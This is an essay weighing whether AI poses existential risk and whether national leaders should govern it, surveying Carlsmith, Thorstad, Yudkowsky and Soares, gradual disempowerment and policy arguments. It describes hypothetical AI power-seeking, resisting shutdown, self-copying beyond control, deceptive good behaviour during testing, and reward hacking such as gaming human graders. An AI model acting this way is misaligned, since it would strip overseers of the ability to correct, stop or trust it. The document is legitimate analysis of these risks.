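# Whether AI is an existential threat that national leaders should govern

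## The claim, its parts and the terms it uses

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity, leaving people alive but with no say over their future. Scientists have raised this possibility since the early years of the computer, and in recent years it has become a political issue. Some people who take it seriously conclude that presidents and prime ministers should take charge of the danger themselves.

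That sentence joins a prediction about a technology to a recommendation about who should deal with it, and the recommendation does not follow from the prediction alone. Nobody doubts that earthquakes kill people, yet few would want a prime minister to run the seismology service. Getting from the danger to the leader's desk takes four premises, and a reader can accept or reject each of them separately:

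1. AI carries a more than negligible existential risk, on a timescale that matters to people now in office.
2. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, will not reduce that risk enough if governments leave them alone.
3. Ordinary ministries, regulators and courts will not do so either without the authority of the national leader, meaning the president, prime minister or equivalent who directs the government.
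4. National governments have means of reducing the risk that work.

The recommendation depends on all four premises. Someone who is 80 per cent confident in each premise, given the ones before it, should be about 41 per cent confident in all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A supporter may reply that 41 per cent is enough when the human future is at stake, and this is partly right, since people insure their houses against fires they think unlikely. But a leader's time is scarce, and a leader who takes charge clumsily can make matters worse. The premises about government therefore need support beyond the size of the danger.

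People can disagree about how large a risk counts as "more than negligible". The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Existential Risks* (2002) that even a chance of about 1 per cent of an existential disaster would merit very serious attention. He thought it misguided to put the total chance, from AI and all other causes, below 25 per cent. On timing, the campaign group ControlAI warns in *Superintelligent AI* that AI that no one can contain could arrive before 2030, when some of today's leaders may still hold office. Even if it arrived later, they would still have some responsibility, because laws and treaties can take many years to prepare.

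### Who rejects which premise

Sceptics about extinction doubt the risk itself. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper, criticises the argument that capable AI systems would tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. The paper counts this as one of the two main arguments for existential risk from AI. It contends that governments' unprecedented level of concern ought to rest on a "correspondingly strong argument", which recent versions of the power-seeking argument do not supply. The force of this objection depends largely on who carries the burden of proof. A flaw in an argument for danger is not evidence of safety, so the objection will not move supporters who think that developers must show their systems to be safe. Sceptics answer that governments cannot reorganise themselves around every imaginable disaster that nobody has ruled out.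 They may still want strict rules on AI for other reasons, such as preventing fraud or discrimination.

Someone can accept that AI is an existential threat and still trust companies to restrain themselves. Developers know their systems better than any official does, and a disaster would ruin them too. Several frontier developers have also volunteered to test their models for abilities that could help an AI system undermine human control, according to Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

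The difficulty is that any company slowing down bears the whole loss, while everyone, including its competitors, shares the benefit. Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, but according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), he has indicated that he joined the race to build it because he believed it would go ahead without him. A developer who reasons this way can sincerely believe AI is dangerous and still build it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the judgements of 272 experts, who assigned responsibility mainly to frontier developers and those who govern them. The study adds that this division works only if both have adequate incentives, and it recommends regulation, liability and compulsory insurance to make developers bear costs that now fall on the public. Mary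 Robinson, a former president of Ireland, says in an endorsement that ControlAI publishes that the risks "cannot be left to voluntary commitments from corporations".

Even if someone must supervise the companies, it need not be a national leader. Defenders of expert agencies think specialists will do it better than politicians. Regulators keep their staff through changes of government, follow legal procedure and have less reason to worry about the next election. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) has senior officials decide how much risk to accept and when to escalate a problem, while security staff, legal oversight bodies and auditors share the rest of the work. That paper concerns governments' own use of AI, so it supports the case for agencies only by analogy. Legislation is perhaps better evidence. Stix and colleagues describe a California law that requires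 frontier developers to report incidents in which they lose control of a model, and a bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have the Department of Energy assess how likely such incidents are. Neither requires a president to manage the danger personally. Supporters of the claim reply that agencies have only the powers and money they are given, and that no regulator can reach an agreement with a rival state on its own authority.

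Someone who thinks that only a world body could succeed will doubt that national governments have means that work. Bostrom gave a reason for this doubt in 2002, when he wrote that even if most countries banned a dangerous technology and enforced the ban, less scrupulous ones could keep developing it. The extent of the disagreement depends on whether a treaty counts as something national governments can do. If it does, the critic strongly wants leaders to take charge, because leaders negotiate treaties. The premise that governments have means that work then fails only for someone who thinks that states cannot reach or keep such an agreement, or that only an authority above them would be enough. Bostrom does not fit neatly on either side, because he wanted an international framework but also held that a powerful state or coalition should be ready to act alone, by force if necessary, if the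 framework failed.

### The main terms

Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that it threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is the plainest case, but a future in which AI systems run the world permanently could also qualify, even if every human were alive and well fed. A catastrophic risk threatens very large harm from which humanity could recover. Bostrom's examples of such "endurable" disasters include a world war fought with conventional weapons. If an AI system helped terrorists make a virus that killed fifty million people, that would be catastrophic but, in this sense, not existential.

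Writers do not always distinguish catastrophic risks from existential ones, though the two differ greatly in scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines a catastrophic outcome as roughly more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion US dollars in losses. Hurricane Katrina alone exceeded the financial threshold. The paper's expert panel gave most of the AI risks it considered more than a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030. A reader could mistake this finding for a forecast of human extinction.

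Bostrom's definition covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential, so on his account a civilisation that stopped developing technology for ever would also have suffered an existential disaster. Campaigners against AI seldom mention this consequence, which means that opponents of a permanent ban on advanced AI can appeal to the same concept as its supporters.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess, but a system that outdid the best scientists, programmers, strategists and negotiators at their own work would. ControlAI defines the word differently, as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". That definition almost immediately implies that no government could stop such a system, whereas the first leaves it to be shown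 that superior intellect brings power over people who control the electricity supply.

One route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. A model might design and train its successor, which would then do the same job faster and better, and so on for many rounds. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that AI could soon start improving itself "without human direction", as Josh Self reported in *Burnham* (2026). A government's worry is largely about time, because a process that runs at the speed of computers may leave ministers only weeks to make decisions that usually take years.

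Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. This is hard because developers do not write a model's aims into it directly. They reward behaviour that looks right, and the model may instead learn something that only coincided with the right behaviour during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a game. The coin always lay in the same spot during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, people graded a system's answers, and the system became better at convincing them that it was right without becoming right more often. A misaligned system need not be malicious or especially clever, because it may, like the coin-collecting agent, be competently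 doing what its training taught it.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. For example, if an AI system copied itself to computers around the world and nobody could find and stop the copies, its developers would have lost control of it, because switching off the original would no longer end its activity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this active loss of control, because the system itself undermines human control. It distinguishes this from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer run things without it. Passive loss of control requires no seizure of power, and its start would be much harder to date.

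Experts have not agreed on a single definition of loss of control. Stix and colleagues compared those in use and found, among other differences, that some imply there is no clear way to recover, while others, including the one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, allow for recovery. They propose three degrees: "deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that they can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example. Only the strict degree is existential in the sense used above. A minister who hears the phrase in a briefing would do well to ask which degree the speaker means, because measures that suit a deviation would be far too weak to prevent extinction, and measures meant to prevent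 extinction would be excessive for a deviation. The scheme leaves out permanent disempowerment without extinction, which Stix and colleagues thought too uncertain to place on their scale, although it is one of the two dangers in the claim.

### From early warnings to a public statement

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, voiced the worry on BBC radio in 1951. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes him supposing that machines might come to think more intelligently than people. Even if people kept the machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, he said, the species would "feel greatly humbled". He called this a new danger that could give us anxiety. In that passage, humiliation seems to have troubled him at least as much as destruction.

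In a 1965 paper, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intellect far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", a phrase that Gizmodo and many others have quoted. Quotations often omit his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, as well as the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

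In 2002 Bostrom, like Good before him, considered superintelligence dangerous but still wanted it. His list of ways humanity could end includes a badly programmed superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Yet he also recommended developing superintelligence early, because it could help people manage other dangers, notably self-replicating nanotechnology. Good and Bostrom therefore gave the claim an account of the danger but very little of its politics, since neither concluded that governments should hold AI back.

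The warning reached a mass audience on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; professors from Chinese universities; and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. Leaders of Meta did not sign.

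In the preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center said it wanted to make the gravest concerns easier to voice and to let experts who held them see how many others did too. The statement is one sentence long, which helped people who disagreed about nearly everything else to sign it. To stay that short, it leaves out any probability, date or remedy, and it does not name anyone who should mitigate the risk. Its comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war suggest different answers. Health ministries and the World Health Organization do most of the routine work on pandemics, whereas national leaders decide whether to use nuclear weapons and whether to join the major treaties that limit them. In the press release, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called on "the AI industry and governments around the world" to confront the risk, which does not specify who within a government should act.

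Later users have sometimes taken the sentence to mean more than it does. ControlAI says on its website that top experts consider the extinction risk from AI to be "on par with nuclear war", and the Center's own press release carried a similar headline. The signatories had agreed only that the two belong on the same list of priorities, not that they are equally dangerous.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite a July 2023 poll of 1,001 US voters in which 70 per cent also endorsed the statement word for word. Such agreement is different from political salience, which is the weight that voters, media and politicians give an issue compared with other issues. A voter can tell a pollster that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and then choose a candidate based on food prices. The poll measured agreement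 with the statement, but a politician deciding what to work on for the next month would also need to know how many people would change their vote because of it.

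## Theoretical arguments about whether AI could end human control

Whether national leaders should govern AI as an existential threat depends first on whether the risk is more than negligible. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so part of the case for that risk has to come from reasoning about how one would behave. The argument of this kind that philosophers have developed in the most detail concerns AI systems that seek power.

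### The argument from power-seeking

An AI system could have a reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it either aim. This argument applies to a system that can make and carry out long plans, understands the world well enough to foresee what it could do with more money, computers or influence, and has come out of training with goals that differ from the ones its developers intended. Whatever those goals are, the system can usually achieve more of them with extra resources, and it can achieve nothing once someone has switched it off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals converge on the same means. For example, a billion dollars would help both someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to collect vintage cars.

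People would be in the way of such a system because they control most of the resources and would want to correct it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) contrasts this with an industrial accident such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to outwit the people cleaning it up.

Carlsmith, who wrote the report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six premises. He estimated the probability that each would hold by 2070, assuming the earlier ones did.

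| Premise | Probability | A reason it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand what power would do for them, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | Progress may be slower |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Collections of specialised tools may do the same work |
| 3. Systems that will not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Training and testing may remove most such tendencies |
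| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller accidents may prompt people to act first |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People may contain it, even after great damage |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems may create a good future |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5 per cent. A reader who thinks recent progress has settled the first premise can replace 0.65 with 1, which raises the result to about 8 per cent. Halving the third premise, on the difficulty of alignment, halves the result to about 2.6 per cent. Carlsmith was hopeful about alignment partly because fifty years is a long time to work on it, so anyone who expects the technology much sooner has some reason to raise the third number as well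 as the first.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that put the overall probability above 10 per cent, without new figures for the separate premises. Certainty that the technology will arrive would alone have raised his original estimate only to 8 per cent, so presumably he had also become more worried about at least one of the later steps.

### The complaint about multiplied guesses

All six numbers are guesses, and multiplying them can make the result seem more rigorous than it is. Carlsmith largely accepts this. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent, and his own central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. He still uses numbers because two people can agree that there is a "significant risk" without discovering that they mean different things. That is a good reason to use numbers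 to find out where people differ, but a poor reason for a finance ministry to put 5 per cent into a cost-benefit calculation. Carlsmith's lowest result matches the 1 per cent that Bostrom thought would merit very serious attention, but that result is also a product of guesses.

Some critics say instead that the method makes the danger look too small. People hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, so the more steps an argument has, the lower its overall probability tends to be when the steps are multiplied together. Someone who never goes above 90 per cent will give a six-step argument at most 53 per cent and a ten-step argument at most 35 per cent, however good the steps are. Carlsmith tested for this by compressing his argument into three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He admits that the check is weak, since by then he was used to thinking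 in six steps. He also points out that not splitting a claim into steps can hide how many things it requires. His figure is a lower bound for this type of disaster because it leaves out some ways it could happen. For example, people might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

In *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, an online discussion of Carlsmith's work, one commenter objected that a 5 per cent risk implies 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the commenter thought was far too high. The estimate depends heavily on whether a person breaks disaster or safety into steps. If safety required six things to go right, and each had an 80 per cent chance given the others, the chance of safety would be only 26 per cent. Carlsmith restated his premises in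 terms of things going well and kept his numbers consistent, but someone who started from that list might well have chosen different numbers.

### Thorstad's challenge to instrumental convergence

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that much follows from this. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* he separates three claims that writers often run together:

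- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Only the last claim supports the case for existential risk, and it is far stronger than the others. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system with several goals might hold back for similar reasons.

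Supporters usually answer that a misaligned system would lack such scruples, and they point to training that went wrong. Researchers rewarded one simulated agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these are very simple systems and that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument works only if systems give almost no weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or have some other goal strong enough to outweigh it.

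He thinks language models make this less likely because they understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was by then far from the best, to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons.

This exchange is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows that the model knew the right answer, but the argument from power-seeking concerns what a system would do. Carlsmith had already argued that a chess program built to lose would not start trying to win if it became more intelligent, even after learning what humans mean by "good". Developers have also recorded models breaking instructions that the models could explain well. Still, breaking an instruction is much less serious than overthrowing humanity, and Thorstad is right that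 supporters have to explain why one would lead to the other. His standard may be too high, however, because he asks whether "a wide range of intelligent agents" would go that far. Carlsmith's argument needs only some deployed systems to do so, provided that together they are powerful enough.

A mathematical version of the argument tries to avoid speculation about motives. Alexander Turner and colleagues, whose 2021 theorems Thorstad examines, measured an agent's power in a situation *s* roughly by how well it could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

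Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V(*s*) is the total reward the agent can get by acting as well as possible from *s* onwards, R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the future. Turner and colleagues proved that situations with more options give at least as much power under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes. To see why this matters for shutdown, suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and choose between outcomes A and B. Shutdown comes first in only two of the six possible rankings of these three outcomes. If staying on opened up nine outcomes, shutdown would come first in a tenth of the rankings.

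Thorstad objects that counting possible goals is little help in predicting which goals an agent will have. There are many more ways to harm an old lady crossing the road than to help her, but this does not make a decent person likely to harm her. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. The same counting argument implies that most agents would choose Dreamland. So either the danger is easy to remedy by giving agents a Dreamland, or counting goals is a poor way to predict behaviour.

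The strength of the counting argument probably depends on the training. The number of dangerous goals matters if training leaves many goals equally compatible with the rewarded behaviour, as it did for the agent that went to the coin's old location, but it is almost irrelevant if training rules most of them out. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the narrower claim that AI systems will resist shutdown with catastrophic results. It argues that the argument from instrumental convergence needs substantial extra assumptions and that the argument from experiments needs substantially more evidence.

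### Yudkowsky and Soares's case for near-certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think estimates of 5 or 10 per cent are far too low. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model can learn goals that differ from what its training rewards, and that nobody can measure the difference by reading the numbers inside the model. Natural selection, similarly, favoured humans who left descendants, yet it produced a species that invented contraception. They conclude that a superintelligence would probably have strange goals, few of which would be best achieved by keeping people alive, and that it would have uses for the matter and energy people need. They do not claim to know how it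 would win, but they compare humanity's position to that of an amateur playing a chess program, who cannot predict the program's moves but can safely predict losing.

They also think that developers can practise alignment only on systems too weak to take over, and must then trust the same methods on the first system strong enough to do so. If the methods failed then, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

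The comparison with evolution is open to challenge. In discussing whether humans stand to AI as chimpanzees stood to humans, Carlsmith noted that people control much of how they train AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, though he still found the comparison with evolution sobering. Developers can test a model, look inside it and train it again. The lack of a second chance would also matter less if abilities rose slowly, because each new system would closely resemble one that developers had already studied. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the resemblance fails at the crucial point, since a system that could succeed in taking over faces a choice that no weaker system faced. This is a serious reason to doubt safety tests, but it gives less support to near-certainty, because pessimists could not rely on evidence from weaker systems either.

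### The singularity argument

A separate dispute is about whether AI's abilities would rise slowly. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) set out I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion in three steps. He argued that AI will first become as intelligent as an average human, soon afterwards more intelligent than any human, and soon after that as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He attached the condition "absent defeaters" to every step. Defeaters include disasters, lack of interest and active prevention, so his conclusion is compatible with governments stopping the process.

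Chalmers also described how faster machines could shorten the wait for still faster ones. If AI systems doing research double their own speed after two years of work, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. If this pattern continued, the intervals would add up to four years, by which time speed would be infinite. Chalmers says that is physically impossible, but he thinks machines might still go far beyond human ability before reaching physical limits.

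A simple equation helps show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose the ability of AI systems, I, grows at the rate dI/dt = c × Iᵏ, where c is a constant. If k is 1, ability grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If k is greater than 1, the percentage keeps rising and ability approaches infinity at a fixed date, which is called hyperbolic growth. If k is less than 1, the percentage falls. Better AI researchers raise k, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas lowers it.

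Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives five reasons to doubt that growth could stay fast enough for long enough:

- Claims this extraordinary need extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. New drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
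- One slow component can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of a task speeds up without limit and the rest does not, the task becomes at most ten times faster.
- Energy, money and the laws of physics limit how far hardware can improve.
- Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

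Thorstad also warns against assuming that growth trends will continue. A 1960 model, for example, projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) argues that even endless self-improvement can produce little total gain. A system that starts at 1 and gains ½, then ¼, then ⅛, halving each time, will never reach 2.

Some researchers who work on advanced AI take the possibility more seriously. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) finds the evidence mixed but says that software research could plausibly bring high enough returns for hyperbolic growth. This only partly answers Thorstad's points about hardware, because new software still needs computers to run and test it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that self-improvement could produce faster-than-exponential growth, but calls sustained hyperbolic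 growth a strong assumption and notes that growth in natural systems usually slows into an S-shaped curve.

If AI progress followed an S-shaped curve, there would be no singularity, but AI could still be dangerous because the curve might flatten well above human ability. For example, in a survey Thorstad cites, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess ratings, but those gains still took programs past every human champion. Every 400 rating points also multiply a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten. Carlsmith's argument does not rely on an intelligence explosion. The speed of progress matters more for how much time people would have to respond than for whether AI becomes dangerous.

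### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) think that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because of voting, boycotts and other deliberate acts, but mainly because these institutions need people. Businesses need workers, whose wages let them decide, as consumers, much of what the economy produces. In the US, labour receives about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes can more easily ignore their citizens.

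AI that did all this work better and more cheaply would remove the need for people. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that did not, and a government that insisted on human officers might fear losing a war. Consumers would have less influence over the economy as wages shrank, and voters would have less influence over governments as those governments came to rely on taxing AI profits. People could also lose influence over culture as AI systems wrote more of what they read and became their companions and advisers. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so alignment in the usual sense would not prevent it.

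One obvious remedy, having the state share out the profits from AI, would give people incomes again but make them depend on a government that no longer depended on them. In the milder outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are comfortable but have little say. In the worst, people cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can use the same resources more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues count permanent disempowerment of this kind as an existential catastrophe. It corresponds to the passive loss of control that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes.

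*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and observes that they all assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. One reason to doubt this is that mass unemployment might bring down governments or provoke strict limits on AI long before people became powerless. But Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and they expect countries that hold back to fall behind those that do not. Nobody has seen an economy that does not need workers, so neither side has a close precedent. Kulveit and colleagues do mention the English landowners who began the industrial revolution rich and lost power to entrepreneurs, which suggests that owning shares in AI companies might not protect people. However, the landowners mostly remained comfortable, so their case fits the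 milder outcomes better than the worst ones.

### Deliberate misuse

When people deliberately misuse AI, for example to launch cyberattacks or develop new biological weapons, the system does what its user wants. Making AI obey its users therefore does not help and could make matters worse. Carlsmith leaves misuse out of his estimate, so the total risk could be higher than his figure. Most attacks that misuse AI would probably be catastrophic rather than existential.

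A small group might do permanent damage more easily by taking power and keeping it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or join a revolt. Automated forces would remove that restraint. This possibility complicates the case for having national leaders govern AI, because they would be unusually well placed to misuse it.

### AI as a normal technology

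In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. They expect AI to transform society as electricity and the internet did, a kind of change they regard as normal. They distinguish inventing new methods from making useful products and from diffusion, the process by which people and organisations adopt those products. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates these stages with a new language model, a legal research tool based on it, and the long process of persuading law firms to use the tool. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and their rules change slowly.

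They also distinguish capability from power, arguing that even a very capable system has only as much power as people give it, and that people have many ways to limit that power. In their view, a system would have to prove reliable in less important work before anyone let it make important decisions, and one that took instructions too literally would soon fail at that earlier work. They therefore want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and are wary of policies that try to keep AI in a few hands. If they are right, Carlsmith's probabilities for his fourth and fifth premises both look too high, because people would notice dangerous systems early and would not have given them much power to misuse.

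Carlsmith considered the possibility that a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well in testing, and for years after deployment, because openly seeking power was not yet worth the risk. Its good record would then be little evidence that it was safe. Carlsmith was unsure how common such deception would be, since it requires a particular set of incentives and people would be looking for it. The same uncertainty affects what *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument", because a checkpoint helps only if people can see the danger when they reach it.

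Slow adoption may also protect society less than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose. A hospital may need ten years to adopt a new system, but a frontier developer can use its latest model in its own research the day it is ready, and recursive self-improvement would begin in that research. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to their essay, argues that even a gradual impact would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, for example, ordinary adoption leads to disaster.

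Narayanan and Kapoor published a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, in September 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users and drawn new readers to their original essay. They found the surge of interest strange and questioned how good people's evidence could be if one product changed their view of AI's whole future. By the same reasoning, the much stronger models of 2026 do not refute their position. Signs that organisations were handing over important decisions quickly and with little testing would be stronger evidence against it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's version of the essay, they say they are stating a worldview and have not tried to answer every counterargument, so it would be unfair to treat the essay as a finished rebuttal.

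Some writers reject Carlsmith's first premise, denying that machines could ever become capable enough, and some philosophers reject his last, denying that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe, for example because wiser beings might replace us. Most of the dispute, though, is about the third, fourth and fifth premises, which concern how hard alignment is, whether misaligned systems would seek power on a large scale, and whether people could stop them if they did. Experiments on existing models can provide some evidence about alignment and power-seeking, but very little about whether governments and companies would recover control after a trillion-dollar disaster, which depends on how well people had prepared for one.

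## Theoretical arguments about whether national leaders should take charge

If the danger is real and people can reduce it by preparing or slowing down, somebody still has to decide how much caution is enough. Companies make most of these decisions today. The usual economic argument for taking some of these decisions away from companies is that a company's mistakes would mostly hurt other people.

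### The externality argument

A frontier developer might release a model sooner by cutting short its safety work. If this raised the probability of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the added 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive would amount to about 8 million expected deaths. If the company had 10,000 employees and investors, they would account for about ten of those expected deaths. Almost all the expected harm would therefore be an externality, which is economists' term for an effect that a decision has on outsiders.

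The company's employees might rationally accept their own share of the risk. American loggers face roughly the same risk of dying at work each year and earn much less than AI researchers. People outside the company face the risk without having agreed to it or being paid for it.

Courts can correct some externalities after harm has occurred. A factory that poisons a river may have to compensate the people downstream, which gives it a reason to be careful. But nobody could sue after an extinction, and even a much smaller disaster could cost more than any developer or insurer could pay. Rules to address the largest AI risks therefore have to work before the harm happens, through inspections, limits or permits.

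The American judge Richard Posner made a more general case for public action in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He thought governments should apply cost-benefit analysis to extreme disasters even when the probabilities are very uncertain, and he put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, a figure he considered conservative. At that price, the developer's 0.1 percentage points would cost $600 billion. Posner also suggested dividing what a government spends on preventing a disaster by what the disaster would cost. A government that spent $600 million a year on preventing extinction from AI would be acting as if that spending removed a one-in-a-million annual risk. Nobody has to estimate the true probability to do this calculation, so it partly avoids the complaint about multiplied guesses, but it cannot show whether the spending does any good. Posner's remedies relied heavily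 on new expert bodies, such as a board to review hazardous research, so his argument supports public action more clearly than it supports action by presidents.

Most of the benefits of AI also go to people outside the companies that build it. About 60 million people die each year, and if advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million more deaths, not far below the 8 million in the example. The externality argument therefore cannot establish that companies are moving too fast, but it does give a good reason to think that they are the wrong people to judge their own speed. Anyone who also counts future generations will lean towards caution, because extinction would prevent those generations from ever living and a delay would not.

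National leaders have a milder version of the same conflict of interest. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population, so a president who cared only about Americans would count roughly 340,000 of the 8 million expected deaths. Those deaths alone would justify a great deal of caution, but the president would still be ignoring 96 per cent of the harm. Rivalry between states can also push governments to hurry, just as competition pushes companies.

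### What companies have done without being forced

Some companies have tried to show that they can restrain themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. He also accepts that a careful company has more influence if it leads the field, but that its lead speeds up everyone else.

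On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make it up, from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a forum post (StanislavKrym 2026), quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

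Forecasters at the AI Futures Project used a forecasting model to estimate that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, mainly because other research at the company continues. Eli Lifland, who reported the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), thinks it slightly understates the effect. The group favours pausing AI research altogether, so it has some reason to find half-measures inadequate, but it rated another of Anthropic's steps more highly. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. The forecasters estimated that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

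Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six-week delay, because Anthropic could lose much of its lead while everyone else gains a few days. This reverses the earlier externality problem, since the company would bear the loss and others would get the benefit.

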